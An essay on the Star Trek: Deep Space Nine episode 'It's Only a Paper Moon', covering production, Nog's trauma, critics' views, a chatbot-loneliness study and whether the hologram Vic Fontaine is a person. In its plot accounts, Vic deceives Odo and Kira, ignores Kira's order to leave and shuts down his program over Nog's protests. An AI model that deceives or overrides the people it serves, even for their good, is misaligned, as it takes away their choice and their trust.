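# "It's Only a Paper Moon" and Vic Fontaine, the self-aware hologram of Star Trek: Deep Space Nine

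## What happens in "It's Only a Paper Moon", and who is Vic Fontaine?

"It's Only a Paper Moon" is the tenth episode of the seventh and last season of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, an American science fiction series that ran from 1993 to 1999. Anson Williams directed it, and Ronald D. Moore wrote the script from a story by David Mack and John J. Ordover. In the episode, a young officer named Nog comes home from a war with a replacement leg. He doesn't want to resume his life, so he moves into a simulation of Las Vegas in 1962. His host is Vic Fontaine, a nightclub singer who knows he is part of the simulation.

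The episode first aired in the last week of 1998, though sources differ on the day. Jammer's Reviews' *It's Only a Paper Moon* gives 28 December, and Reactor's *Star Trek* (2014) rewatch column, by the novelist Keith R.A. DeCandido, gives 30 December. Both may be right, because the series had no network, and the local stations that bought it in syndication had some freedom over when to show it. *Day* (1998), an entry in theLogBook.com's calendar of television history, records that a week-long window for this episode opened on the 28th.

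### The station, the war and the holosuite

Deep Space Nine is a 24th-century space station near the planet Bajor. Captain Benjamin Sisko commands it for Starfleet, the exploration and military service of the United Federation of Planets. The station is also a port with shops and a bar. The bar's owner, Quark, is one of the Ferengi, a people devoted to profit. The Dominion War runs from the end of the fifth season until the final episode. In it, the Federation fights the Dominion, an empire from the other side of the galaxy whose infantry, the Jem'Hadar, do most of its killing.

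Quark also rents out holosuites, which are rooms that simulate places and people. On starships, these rooms are called holodecks. The people and objects inside are holograms, which in *Star Trek* are made of light and force fields controlled by a computer. They are solid to the touch, so a visitor can lean on a simulated bar or get punched. The software that produces a particular place and its characters is called a program. Customers run one for an hour or an evening, then shut it off. Most of the characters believe their simulated world is real.

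Nog is Quark's nephew. He begins the series as a petty delinquent who gets Sisko's son Jake into trouble, then surprises everyone by asking Sisko to recommend him to Starfleet Academy. His father Rom is a gifted engineer who never made anything of his talent, and Nog does not want to end up the same way. He becomes the first Ferengi in Starfleet, and by the seventh season he is a keen ensign, the lowest rank of officer.

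Nog loses his leg in "The Siege of AR-558", which aired six weeks before "It's Only a Paper Moon". AR-558 is a barren planet where Starfleet troops are holding a captured Dominion communications array. According to *The Siege of AR 558 (episode)* in Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, 43 of the original 150 are still alive when Sisko arrives with supplies, and they have been at the front for five months, though under regulations they should have been relieved after ninety days. Sisko stays to help. He sends Nog out with a scouting party because Ferengi hearing is exceptionally sharp, and Quark, who has come along unwillingly, objects. The scouts find the Jem'Hadar camp but are ambushed on the way back, and Nog is shot in the left leg below the knee. Julian Bashir, the station's doctor, has to amputate. From his bed Nog asks Sisko whether the array was worth it, and Sisko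 can only hope to God that it was.

Before the mission, Bashir collects a recording that Vic has made for the troops. As they wait behind their barricades for the battle's last assault, Bashir uses the base's sound system to play Vic singing "I'll Be Seeing You", a 1938 song that became a favourite during the Second World War. Nog hears it while lying in the infirmary.

Executive producer Ira Steven Behr, who wrote the episode with Hans Beimler, recalled that behind the scenes "a lot of people didn't want us to do the episode". According to Memory Alpha, the writers deliberately put their least experienced fighters on the planet and kept the hardened ones away, and the director, Winrich Kolbe, drew on his memories of waiting during his own service in Vietnam. Nog's wound is one of many misfortunes in the story, which ends with the casualty lists and leaves what happened to him afterwards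 for a later episode.

### Vic Fontaine

In the story, Vic was created by Felix, a programmer and friend of Dr. Bashir who supplies him with holosuite programs. Vic is the star singer in Felix's simulation of a 1962 Las Vegas lounge and hotel, and unlike most holograms, he knows he is one. He talks in the slang of the period, calls his visitors "pally", and jokes about his own photons. He also gives advice, mostly about love. In his first episode, "His Way", which aired in April 1998, he brings together Odo, the station's reticent security chief, and Kira Nerys, its first officer, partly by trickery. Later he tells Bashir and Quark to get over a woman who has married someone else. After she dies, he sings for her widower, Worf, who smashes up the lounge mid-song.

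Behr had wanted such a character for years. He was a lifelong enthusiast for the Las Vegas of the Rat Pack, the circle of entertainers around Frank Sinatra and Dean Martin. During the fourth season, he and another writer, Robert Hewitt Wolfe, drafted a test scene for a singer who would occasionally appear to give romantic advice. His first choice was Frank Sinatra Jr., a known *Star Trek* fan, but Sinatra Jr. wanted to play an alien, not a singer. A year later, Behr tried to fit the scene into a fifth-season episode with Steve Lawrence in mind, but Lawrence was unavailable and the scene ran too long. Behr returned to the idea when the slow courtship of Odo and Kira gave Vic something to do, and he built a whole episode around him.

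The producers considered Tom Jones, Robert Goulet and Jerry Vale for Vic. Then Behr met James Darren, a singer and actor who had been a teen idol around 1960, signing autographs at a memorabilia show in North Hollywood. Darren turned the part down three times because he thought a singer playing a singer was too obvious, and accepted only after his agent got him to read the script. He arrived at the audition talking about where to find the right tuxedos and offering to wear a pair of Dean Martin's shoes that he owned, and Behr took some time to notice that he was already performing. Darren could draw on his own experience, having flown to Las Vegas in Sinatra's private plane, with Sinatra's children, to watch Sinatra and Martin at the Sands.

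Tim Lynch (1999), who reviewed each episode for Usenet discussion groups, complained in *Lynch's Spoiler Review* that Vic had been "an annoying super-character" who could advise anybody about anything and do things with his own program that no other hologram could. He had mixed expectations for "It's Only a Paper Moon" because he thought the loss of Nog's leg was a promising subject but a long visit with Vic was not.

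### The story

Nog returns to the station walking with a cane. His friends and family applaud him at the airlock, but he walks off without attending the party they have prepared. The doctors have told him that his new leg is sound and that the pain in it is psychological. Over the next few days he skips physical therapy, makes no progress with the station's counselor, Ezri Dax, and sleeps eighteen hours a day. When awake, he plays Vic's recording of "I'll Be Seeing You" repeatedly, until Jake, who shares his quarters, tells him to rent a holosuite if he wants to hear it.

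Vic sings the song for Nog in fifteen different arrangements, and Nog asks to stay the night. His medical orders let him choose where to recover, and he chooses Vic's hotel suite. Sisko calls together the people closest to Nog to discuss it. Most of them dislike the plan, but Dax thinks Nog may be looking for treatment in his own way, and they let him try.

So the program stays on, and Nog and Vic become companions. They watch westerns on television, and Vic replaces Nog's plain cane with a slimmer, more stylish one. When Jake brings a date to the lounge and she calls Nog a hero, Nog overturns the table and punches Jake, and Vic throws him out of the show. Afterwards Nog offers to sort out Vic's accounts and finds that the business is doing better than Vic thought. Soon he is planning a new casino and greeting high rollers at the door, and he has forgotten about the cane. When Rom and his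 wife Leeta visit, he has little time for them.

Vic, meanwhile, has been sleeping in a bed and going to work each day, and he likes it. No customer had ever left him running long enough to do this before. A conversation with Dax makes him realize that Nog cannot stay for good. Vic tells Nog to leave, Nog refuses, and Vic shuts the program down. Nog, left in a bare room with his old cane, tries and fails to restart it. Miles O'Brien, the station's chief engineer, explains that Vic can stay off if he chooses. Vic then comes back to argue with Nog, who admits that he is frightened. He went to war believing that nothing very bad could happen to him, and now he knows that he can die. Vic answers that Nog will die in the holosuite too, only little by little.

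Nog goes home. When Leeta asks whether he is all right, he replies, "No, but I will be." He starts limited duty, a few hours a day, and then visits Vic to thank him. As a present, he has arranged with Quark for Vic's program to run 26 hours a day, the full length of the station's day, so Vic can now have the uninterrupted life he had briefly experienced. Vic celebrates by singing "I've Got the World on a String".

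### From Quark's bar to Vic's lounge

The story that Mack and Ordover sold contained very little of this. In 1995 they, both from the world of *Star Trek* novels, pitched an episode set entirely in Quark's bar. Reactor gives its title as "Everybody Comes to Quark's", after *Everybody Comes to Rick's*, the play behind the film *Casablanca*. Ordover, quoted in MetaFilter's *Star Trek* (2016) rewatch thread, reasoned that the cheapest pitch would be the most attractive, so they offered a script with no visual effects, hardly any alien makeup and "only one set to light". Every other business would be shut for a Bajoran holiday, and several small plots would cross in the bar.

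The writers bought the pitch but could not make it work. In an account from the magazine *Cinefantastique*, reprinted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* review, Moore says everybody liked the idea of a full day in the bar, from opening to closing, but nobody knew what to put in it. "Starship Down", from the same round of pitches, went into production almost at once, while this story waited about three years. With the series about to end, someone suggested moving it to Vic's lounge. The *Star Trek* thread on MetaFilter credits Behr, though Moore thought it might have been either Behr or himself. Behr also saw that a set of light plots needed a serious one to hold them together, and the loss of Nog's leg could provide it.

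Mack claims little credit for the result. He says that when Moore asked him and Ordover to write a new outline, the staff had already decided that Nog would come home from AR-558 and take refuge with Vic. Mack and Ordover contributed the reason, which was that Nog had post-traumatic stress disorder, the lasting fear, withdrawal and unwanted reliving of events that can follow extreme danger. In Mack's description, Nog had confronted his own mortality, and this had destroyed his youthful belief in invulnerability and in the glory of war. That was a substantial contribution, since without it the story would have little to explain Nog's retreat beyond his sore leg and his liking for a song.

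The plan was still to have three storylines. Moore dropped two of them while writing the script because, according to Reactor, they were too slight and kept interrupting the main one. DeCandido, a close friend of both Mack and Ordover, regrets the loss of some of that material. The finished episode still resembles the old pitch, with people dropping in at a bar for a scene and leaving while one customer stays. The University of Southern California's archives hold Moore's binder for the episode, part of a set that contains outlines and successive script drafts, often with his handwritten notes.

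Moore answered viewers' questions about the episode online at the time. When one complained that the songs were padding, he replied that he had chosen each one to comment on Nog's situation. The title song, which plays while Nog turns himself into a casino manager, is about a cardboard world that would stop being make-believe if the right person believed in the singer. The flashbacks to Nog being shot came from "The Siege of AR-558", but the crew filmed new material of him on his sickbed listening to Vic. Another viewer asked what Quark got in return for permanently losing a holosuite. The writers had discussed having Quark exploit Vic for profit but decided against it. Moore guessed that Nog paid from the same slush fund of Sisko's that covered O'Brien's bar bill.

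### An episode for two guests

Neither of the leads belonged to the regular cast. Aron Eisenberg had played Nog since the first episode and Darren had played Vic for less than a year, but the credits listed both as guest stars, and in this kind of television a guest star usually supports a regular. *Deep Space Nine* gave its secondary characters a lot of attention but, as the m0vie blog observes, normally paired them with a regular. Worf accompanied the Klingon general Martok, Quark was paired with Rom, and Jake went with Nog in an earlier story about a ship crewed by cadets. In "It's Only a Paper Moon" the regulars get a few minutes each. Lynch hoped that the actors playing Odo and Worf had been filming something else that day, since they had apparently spent hours in makeup to deliver one line between them.

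Readers commenting on Reactor's column pointed out a precedent in "Lower Decks", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* about junior officers. The experiment was still a risk, and Mack credits Moore with taking it. Eisenberg worked every day of the shoot and appeared in nearly every scene. The script for Nog's confession to Vic said only that Nog gets emotional, and Eisenberg decided on the set that Nog had to cry. Lynch found the sobbing uneven and thought the material slightly beyond Eisenberg. Combat veterans who contacted Eisenberg after the broadcast told him that the performance was true to life.

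Darren had more to do than in any earlier script, and for once Vic had to be wrong about something. This won over Lynch, who gave the episode nine out of ten and admitted, with some surprise, that he had liked Vic.

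## Does Vic help Nog recover, or help Nog hide?

Vic does both, often by the same act. StarTrek.com's essay *Nog and the Post-Traumatic Progress of Star Trek Characters* lists avoidance among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, so any place where Nog can rest from his life also lets him avoid it. Vic gives him such a place and mostly cares for him well there. His mistake is not thinking about how Nog's stay will end until somebody else brings it up.

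### A song, a bed and a cane

By the time Nog reaches the lounge, he has spent three weeks with counselors on Starbase 235, and he tells Dax that he is sick of talking about his feelings. His doctors scanned the leg, found no activity in its pain receptors and concluded that he must be imagining the pain. *Episode Synopsis*, Tracy Hemenover's scene-by-scene account on the fan site TrekCore, records that when Nog says his leg hurts all the time, Vic answers "I believe you", and Nog replies that Vic is the only one who does.

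TrekToday's *Retro Review* calls the lack of support for wounded soldiers appalling, and objects that neurons can keep firing after the cause of a trauma is gone. The doctors may well be right that nothing is physically wrong with Nog's leg. DeCandido notes in his Reactor column that Nog moves quickly and easily without his cane when he later attacks Jake. But the criticism stands either way, because pain can be real without a physical cause. Nog seems to hear the diagnosis as an accusation, and Vic gets further with him by not arguing.

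The song is harder to judge. Nog says it helped him once when he was unhappy, and the StarTrek.com essay treats it as a way of coping. TrekToday's reviewer wonders whether it instead keeps returning him to the helplessness he felt when he first heard it. Both could be true, since the comfort and the injury belong to the same memory. Playing it alone in bed had not helped him recover, but in the lounge he hears it with other people.

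Vic finds it odd that anyone would convalesce in a holosuite, but he immediately agrees to let Nog stay. He doesn't ask why Nog wants to stay away from his life, and he sets no date for leaving. This is a relief to Nog, who is worn out by questions. He had been sleeping most of the day, but soon he is dressing for the evening show. Because Vic doesn't ask, though, nobody finds out what Nog is afraid of.

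Vic's cleverest treatment is a new cane. It is a copy of one owned by the film star Errol Flynn, cut down to Nog's height, with a cigarette lighter in the handle. Vic warns Nog that it might not hold his full weight. Nog admits that he doesn't need to put his full weight on it, and Vic doesn't comment. Vic had already told Dax that he had ideas for weaning Nog off the old cane and that he wouldn't push. So Nog discovers for himself that his leg will hold him, without having to concede that the doctors were right. The new cane is also a nightclub accessory, which makes the fantasy more comfortable, but Nog's improvement lasts after the program shuts down. He then has only his old cane, and he forgets it on the floor when he finally walks out.

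When Vic and Nog watch the western *Shane*, Vic's tact stops Nog just as he comes very close to talking about his own wound. Nog is bothered that the hero, who has just taken a bullet in the arm, rides away without bleeding or seeming to be in pain. As the m0vie blog quotes the scene, Vic soothes him by telling him to take it easy, because it's only a movie. A counselor might have asked Nog a question at that point, though Nog had moved into the hotel partly to get away from people's questions.

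### The fight and the account books

Jake's date, Kesha, means well when she calls Nog a hero. Then she happens to glance at his leg, and he takes everything she says afterwards as an insult. In *Mark Watches 'Deep Space Nine': S07E10*, Mark Oshiro (2017), writing from personal experience of trauma, sympathizes with Nog's anger because people now stare at his disability or avoid discussing it directly, but does not sympathize with his punching Jake.

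Most people on the station have been careful around Nog. Vic treats him as a customer who has hit another customer, and orders him out of the club. When Nog apologizes, Vic points out that he isn't the one who got hit. This is good for Nog, who has to answer for what he did like anyone else. But Nog only goes as far as Vic's suite upstairs, and though he promises to make things right with Jake, we don't see him do anything about it until the end of the episode, when he is back in uniform and buys Jake and Kesha dinner. Vic also jokes about the cause of the fight, saying he must remember never to pay Nog a compliment, and doesn't ask why the word "hero" is so painful to him.

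The same night, Vic complains that he is tired and still has his books to do, and Nog offers to do them. The StarTrek.com essay counts Nog's work on the casino as creative therapy, in which patients use art to deal with painful experience. Designing a casino might qualify, but bookkeeping surely doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the work needs doing and Nog is good at it, so he can be useful again in a place where the war doesn't exist.

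Nog could finish putting the books in order, but a new casino would need running indefinitely. DeCandido sees the plan as sad because Nog joined Starfleet to become more than his father, and is now ready to settle for managing the money of a business that doesn't exist. Nog knows the casino is make-believe. When Dax protests that he is in a holosuite, Nog replies that of course he is, and that this is no reason not to build. He wants the casino anyway because nothing there can hurt him. Clint Worthington, writing for Syfy in 2019, called it Nog's security blanket.

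By the time Rom and Leeta visit, Nog has improved a great deal but is in some danger of losing his family. Vic proudly tells Dax that Nog ran up some stairs the other day. Nog, meanwhile, treats his father and stepmother like customers. He shows them to a table, learns that Rom has won a promotion, and offers to throw a party. When he hears that O'Brien threw one the night before, he says he probably couldn't have got away anyway, then leaves to look after a high roller. DeCandido singles out the long shot that follows, in which Rom and Leeta sit holding hands and looking miserable.

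That scene counters a complaint in Zack Handlen's 2014 *A.V. Club* review of the episode. He thought the script gave no reason to prefer the real world except that it is real, since Nog's family could easily visit him. They do visit, but it does them very little good.

### Who is looking after Nog?

Three officers share responsibility for Nog: Sisko is his commander, Bashir his doctor and Dax his counselor. At the meeting about Nog's move, Bashir backs Dax's idea of letting it play out. Sisko wants somebody to explain the situation to Vic, so Dax goes. Quark reluctantly absorbs the cost. Nobody says how long this should last or what would count as a bad sign, and Vic, a nightclub singer, takes over the daily care of a traumatized patient. One reader of DeCandido's column remarked that the series treats counseling as mere advice, as though it required no research or qualifications. Handlen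 noticed that nobody mentions medication.

TrekToday's reviewer asks why none of Nog's family or friends tries to reach him inside the simulation. Quark could have brought him a business proposition and Rom an engineering project, and Bashir, who was involved with the program, could have treated him there. Jake could have told him about discovering his own terror under fire, and Dax could have drawn on the memories of her predecessor, Jadzia, who was killed. People do visit the lounge, but only as customers or to check on Nog. This is the best of the criticisms. If his family had taken some part in his life in Las Vegas, he might have left it gradually instead of having to choose between Vic and the station.

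Dax tries to take charge again. She tells Vic that Nog can't hide forever, and Vic replies that the kid has had too much reality lately and reminds her of her own advice not to push. She then claims to outrank Vic because he is a hologram, a line TrekToday's reviewer finds pathetic. It doesn't work. Starfleet's regulations let Nog spend his medical leave where he likes, and he says he will resign his commission if Dax insists. Her authority over him depended on his wanting to be an officer, which he is no longer sure he wants.

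Vic has several reasons to let Nog stay, so he is not a neutral judge of when Nog should go. His job is to please the customer, and DeCandido thinks he takes Nog's side against Dax because Nog called up the program. Handlen also sees Vic as built to please, but adds that he is enjoying himself, because with Nog there he has a life between shows for the first time. A reader at Jammer's Reviews suggests a kinder motive, that Vic has made a friend and would miss him. Both are happy and Nog's leg is getting better, so Vic has little cause to suspect that anything is wrong. Human therapists can also have a stake in keeping a patient, but they have professional rules and colleagues to restrain them, while Vic has only Dax.

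Dax's second attempt goes much better than her first, through either cleverness or luck. Vic mentions that he is taking Nog to Tahoe to meet "Sammy", and Dax says she supposes Sammy will persuade Nog to go home. When Vic looks startled, she laughs and says he must have planned it all, since he would never let Nog live out his life in a holosuite and the casino is obviously a ploy. Vic forces a laugh and agrees. She says how glad Rom and Leeta will be to have Nog back, and leaves the timing to Vic.

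DeCandido thinks Dax really does mistake Vic's drifting for a master plan. He marked the episode down partly because a counselor trusts a hologram to do her job and the hologram does it better. Jammer's Reviews, the m0vie blog and several readers who replied to DeCandido read her mistake as a pretence, and the scene supports their reading. Giving Vic an order had failed, she has just watched Nog brush off his family, and everything she claims to believe about Vic is something she wants him to do. If she is pretending, she is treating Nog through the one person he listens to, which is reasonable counseling. It is still a gamble, because we never learn what she would have done if Vic had missed the hint.

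### The shutdown and the confession

That night, Vic rolls up Nog's blueprints and tells him to go. He ends the program while Nog is still begging to talk about it tomorrow.

This is reckless as treatment. Vic apparently warns nobody, even though Nog has told him he doesn't want to go back to his life. Nog ends up alone in an empty room, pulling at the circuitry, and O'Brien finds him only because the tampering registered as a fault. O'Brien tells Nog they miss him at work, then leaves.

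Handlen objects that Vic forces Nog out when Nog ought to choose to go. He asks why we should believe Nog can cope outside if he won't leave of his own free will. He would have liked to see Nog's homesickness grow until it outweighed his fear. The shutdown somewhat supports Handlen's objection, because Nog doesn't leave when Vic turns the program off. He stays where he is and tries to turn it on again.

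Vic succeeds when he comes back and asks Nog why he can't leave, which he didn't ask on the first night. Nog admits that he is afraid of dying. If he stays with Vic, he says, "at least I know what the future is going to be like." Vic replies that he has no idea what will happen to Nog out there, and that Nog has to play the cards he gets. He doesn't promise that Nog will be all right, which might not be true while the war is still going on. Nog walks slowly to the door, hesitates and goes through it. Vic has narrowed his choices by force, but Nog makes the final decision to leave himself.

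Handlen's other charge is that the confession works as a cure-all, with Nog breaking down, explaining himself, and then being fine. The pace does give that impression, since Nog goes straight from his tears to his family's arms and is in uniform in his next scene. One reader at Jammer's Reviews thought the recovery should have taken three episodes. But Moore didn't write a cure. Nog answers Leeta, "No, but I will be", his return to duty is only partial, and he tells Vic that he feels older. Oshiro was grateful for this, and points out that no treatment works for everyone and that time doesn't always heal. Through the confession, Nog and the audience learn what the trouble is. Treatment ought to start there, but the episode shows none of what comes next.

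Wounded veterans seem to have found the episode convincing. Eisenberg brought up their praise in several interviews, according to IMDb's page on the episode, and became emotional when he talked about them in *What We Left Behind*, a 2018 documentary about the series. A commenter at Jammer's Reviews had expected a superficial treatment of a serious subject, and later met Eisenberg in Las Vegas and thanked him on behalf of veterans. People who disliked the episode had less reason to get in touch. The veterans were also recognizing Nog's state of mind and Eisenberg's performance of it, not endorsing Vic's methods. A viewer can believe Nog's distress and still think that somebody should have been waiting outside the holosuite.

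### Barclay's crewmates and a chatbot named Sam

*Star Trek* had already told a story about hiding in a simulation in "Hollow Pursuits", a 1990 episode of *The Next Generation*. Reginald Barclay is an anxious engineer whose crewmates call him "Broccoli" behind his back. In the June 2026 essay *The programmable Other*, Peggy Vermeesch, a Jungian counselor, describes how he fills the holodeck with submissive caricatures of the crew. He dominates the men, and the women admire and look after him. His fantasies include the ship's counselor, Deanna Troi, so when his superiors send him to the real Troi for help, he panics and goes back to the holodeck. He confesses to Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer, that the people he has made there are more real to him than anyone outside.

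Vic has opinions of his own and can make Nog leave. Barclay's holodeck companions behave as he wants them to and can't send him away, so it takes someone outside the program, La Forge, to get him out, with an engineering emergency that Barclay helps to solve. Barclay's later history suggests that such a recovery may not last. In "Pathfinder", an episode of *Voyager*, he is lonely on Earth and has recreated another ship's crew on a holodeck. He plays poker with them and sleeps in simulated quarters.

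Vermeesch links Barclay's retreat to an experiment that Ruo-Ning Li and four colleagues published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted Sam, a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15. Karina Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026) reports that both texting groups averaged eight to ten messages a day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam eased bad moods but reduced loneliness no more than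 the journal did. Lila Metko writes in the newsletter *BrainPost* that, in the following week, students with a human partner were more than twice as likely to keep up the conversation as those with Sam.

The experiment shows that a program can make people feel better without making them less lonely. Something similar happens to Nog, who cheers up in the lounge while he neglects his family at their table. But we can't conclude from the experiment whether a few weeks with Vic would help a traumatized soldier. Few of the students were severely lonely to begin with, and the human pairs had met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

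Unlike Sam, Vic gets tired and worries about his accounts, so Nog can show him empathy, which could matter to Nog's recovery. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students expressed less towards Sam. The researchers, quoted in Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot*, suspect that people may need to give empathy as well as receive it. The experiment didn't test this explanation, so applying it to Nog and Vic is a further guess. The experiment also didn't test a chatbot meant to improve people's dealings with one another. Li and colleagues suggest, in a passage Vermeesch quotes, that such a chatbot might do far more good than a substitute companion.

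## Is Vic a person, and how free is he?

Vic knows what he is, makes his own plans and can refuse to appear. It is harder to say whether he also feels anything, partly because *Star Trek*'s scripts often use "sentience" to mean intelligence and self-awareness. Strictly, sentience is the capacity to feel and experience, which a very clever machine might lack. Personhood is the standing of someone whose interests and choices other people must respect. Most of Vic's friends come to treat him as a person without settling whether he feels anything, but they have less success in making him free.

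### What Vic does without being told

When Bashir shows off his new program in "His Way", he mentions Vic's self-awareness as if it were a nice extra. Handlen, reviewing that episode, couldn't believe how casually Bashir mentions it, given what it implies about artificial intelligence and servitude. Vic explains his self-awareness by saying that a man working Las Vegas in the sixties had "better know the score".

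Odo comes to Vic privately for advice about Kira. Vic seats him on stage at a piano that plays itself, sends him on a double date, and creates a singer named Lola who looks exactly like Kira. Odo gives up on Lola because he knows that Vic programmed her to find him irresistible. Vic then transfers himself into another holosuite, where the real Kira is meditating. She tells him to leave, but he stays until she agrees to have dinner with Odo. Then, as Hemenover recounts, he calls Odo's office over the station's communication system and claims to have improved Lola. Odo arrives believing that his date is a hologram, which relaxes him enough to be charming. When he learns that she is the real Kira, he flees, Kira glares at Vic, and Vic ends his own program.

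To do this, Vic has to keep track of what Odo and Kira each believe and predict how Odo will behave under a false belief. Nobody asked him to do it, and he shows little respect for either of them. Handlen finds the copy of Kira creepy, though he admits that Vic, being a program himself, might not see the problem.

Afterwards Odo thanks him, and Vic asks Odo to leave the program running for a few minutes because he feels like singing. The favor is small, but Vic asks it for himself, eight months before Nog moves in.

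In "It's Only a Paper Moon", Vic wants more of a life. On the night of the fight, he complains of being tired, which he has never been before. When Nog asks whether he dreams, Vic just says good night. Darren Mooney of the m0vie blog thinks Vic is hiding that he doesn't know. When Vic tells Nog to go, he says he has had a life, including the newspaper and the card games, and calls it "a precious thing". He then shuts the program down, which as far as he knows means giving up that life.

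Nog can't get Vic back. O'Brien says Vic can control his own program because his matrix, the part of the software that makes him who he is, differs a little from a standard hologram's. Nog asks whether this means that Vic has free will. "I'm an engineer, not a philosopher," says O'Brien, echoing Dr. McCoy from the original *Star Trek*. The line is a joke, but it's also a fair answer. O'Brien can tell that Vic controls his program, but whether Vic's choices are free depends on what makes any choice free, which O'Brien can't learn from the circuitry.

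### Is Vic only following his program?

DeCandido's Reactor column accepts that Vic is self-aware but maintains that he can do only what he's programmed to do. The column's rule that Vic sides with whoever called up the program explains the argument with Dax, but not why he shuts the program down while Nog is yelling at him to stop. It also doesn't explain "His Way", where Kira is the customer in her own holosuite and Vic ignores her.

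DeCandido could reply that Felix gave Vic a broader instruction, to do customers good whether they like it or not. That explanation would fit every scene, but we could no longer learn much from it about whether Vic is a person. Christopher L. Bennett, replying to DeCandido, suggested that Vic could be self-aware and still have programmed drives, just as the Doctor, the holographic physician of *Star Trek: Voyager*, has a built-in drive to heal people. Humans don't choose their basic drives either. Felix presumably also gave Vic the ability to switch himself off, so using it doesn't prove that Vic has escaped his design, but Felix didn't decide that Vic should use it that night for Nog's sake.

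Handlen also raises the possibility, without adopting it, that the program is adjusting to Nog, who badly needs somewhere to hide, by simulating a more complete Vic for him. This is more plausible than it sounds. Vic's tiredness, for example, comes just when Nog needs something to do, and gives Nog a reason to take over the accounts. Even the eviction could be part of how the program serves Nog.

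Vic's behavior when Nog isn't there counts against the idea that the fuller Vic is a show for Nog's benefit. He picks up the forgotten cane and smiles after Nog has walked out. At the end, after Nog has left for dinner, Vic looks around the empty lounge and marvels at his twenty-six hours a day. Handlen himself thinks the episode strongly implies that Vic's consciousness is expanding, and is annoyed that the writers take so little interest in it.

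But a program might simulate Vic's daily life even when no one is there. Some readers of DeCandido's column argued over why a hologram would need to sleep or do bookkeeping. Bennett compared Vic's Las Vegas to an open-world video game, whose designers give characters daily routines so that the place feels inhabited wherever the player looks. He also suggested that the program could fill in the missing hours when it came back on, so that Vic would find his books already done. Vic's own account is evidence against this second idea, because he describes sleeping in a bed every night as something new.

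For Mooney, Vic becomes a person by doing what people do. He sleeps, works, reads the paper and sees his friends, and these small things add up to a life, with no computer malfunction needed to explain it. Of the readings, this is the closest to what Vic says about himself. It can't be the full explanation, because the musicians and the men he plays cards with have been running for just as long, and nobody supposes they have become people. Vic was also scheming, and asking for time to sing, well before he had slept in a bed. Running without interruption must have added something to a mind he already had. It let him look forward to things, like the new casino and the trip to Tahoe, and so gave him more to lose.

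None of this proves that he feels anything. Felix set out to imitate a Las Vegas entertainer, and a good imitation would complain of being tired after a long day whether or not it felt tired. Vic's word doesn't settle the question, because some of what he says about himself is made up. For example, although he never had a childhood, he later says that he and a rival have hated each other since they were kids.

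With other people we get past this difficulty partly by noticing that they are built like us. Vic isn't, so we would need to know how his matrix produces what he says and does, and O'Brien tells us only that it's unusual. Because Vic is fictional, there may be no further fact to find. The writers clearly want us to believe in his feelings, and the ending loses its force if there is nobody to receive Nog's gift. That's a good reason to watch the episode as if Vic has feelings, but it wouldn't show that a real program behaving like him felt anything.

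### "I'm not a person"

Vic is the most determined skeptic of his own personhood. He tells Nog that he's a hologram and not a person, that the hotel is nowhere, and that everything in the program except Nog, including Vic himself, is an illusion. After the shutdown, he says that compared with Nog he is "hollow as a snare drum".

This conflicts with everything else Vic says that night. When Nog insists that Las Vegas is real to both of them, Vic agrees that it's very real to him. He has just learned how much it means to live. An illusion can't learn that or find anything precious, and Las Vegas can't be real to Vic unless he exists.

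Part of the speech is true. There is no city outside the hotel, and Nog's casino will never employ anyone or make any money that he can spend. But Vic treats the unreality of the place as proof of his own. Perhaps he believes it, since he has spent his existence as an evening's entertainment and cheerfully calls himself a "lightbulb". More likely he is overstating the case to get Nog to leave. In "His Way" he deceives people for their own good, and here he stops calling himself hollow once Nog is safe. When Nog comes back in uniform, Vic thanks him for the chance to see what it's like to have a life.

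TrekToday's reviewer, who considers Vic as sentient as *Voyager*'s Doctor, objects that viewers are supposed to dismiss him as a phony even though he's the only one Nog could confess to. Handlen summarizes Vic's case as telling Nog to live his life because Vic wishes he had one. That is a much better argument than the one about illusions, because Vic can envy Nog the family, career and station full of people he has to go back to and still be someone himself.

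### Twenty-six hours a day

Nog arranges for Vic's program to run continuously as a gift, and nobody asks Vic first whether he wants it. Nog can safely guess that he does, since Vic has told him how wonderful it is to run all the time, and Vic can switch himself off if he tires of it. But we don't hear anyone discuss with him how long the arrangement will last, or whether he'd prefer something else, such as regular trips to other programs.

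Before Nog came along, Vic's longest run was six or seven hours. Now he can go to bed knowing that there will be a morning, and he can spend time with no customers around. But his troubles also last as long as his pleasures do. In an earlier episode, Worf wrecks the lounge and Vic complains about it. Ex Astris Scientia's *Deep Space Nine (DS9) Season 7 Reviews* points out that the complaint makes sense if the program runs as though it were the real world, though it may seem silly when somebody could restore the furniture at the push of a button.

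Vic can turn himself off whenever he wants. Nog can't bring him back, and O'Brien doesn't try, so nobody can make him perform. Vic can evidently turn himself back on too, and Bennett, in his replies to DeCandido, took this as a hint that Vic has some awareness even while he's off. If so, what being off is like would matter a great deal to Vic, but none of his friends ask him about it.

To keep running, Vic needs a working holosuite and somebody's permission. In "His Way" he can end the program whenever he likes, but he has to ask Odo for a few extra minutes of singing. Nog's bargain spares him from asking every night, but Quark still owns the holosuite. The program, which Memory Alpha lists as "Bashir 62", was a present from Felix to Bashir. Whatever Quark gets for the holosuite time comes from Nog, or from Sisko if Moore's guess about the slush fund is right. Vic can't take over the payments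 because his casino earns only simulated dollars.

If Quark changes his mind, Vic has nowhere of his own to go, and no one mentions any legal claim he could make. Quark is not an ideal landlord, either. A reader at Jammer's Reviews recalls that Quark later declines to help Vic out of trouble because he considers Vic the competition.

Vic can call people on the station and move between holosuites, but he can't walk downstairs to Quark's bar with Nog, and the series never shows him outside a holographic environment, as Giant Freakin Robot notes. TrekToday's reviewer sees the roles reversed by the end, when Nog, back in Starfleet, reaches out to a trapped hologram. David R. George III's 2017 novel *The Long Mirage*, which continues the story after the series, takes up Vic's dependence on the station. According to Reactor, the station has been destroyed by the time of the novel, and Vic's program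 survives in a temporary simulator while Nog struggles to get it fully working on the replacement station.

### Frankie Eyes and the reset

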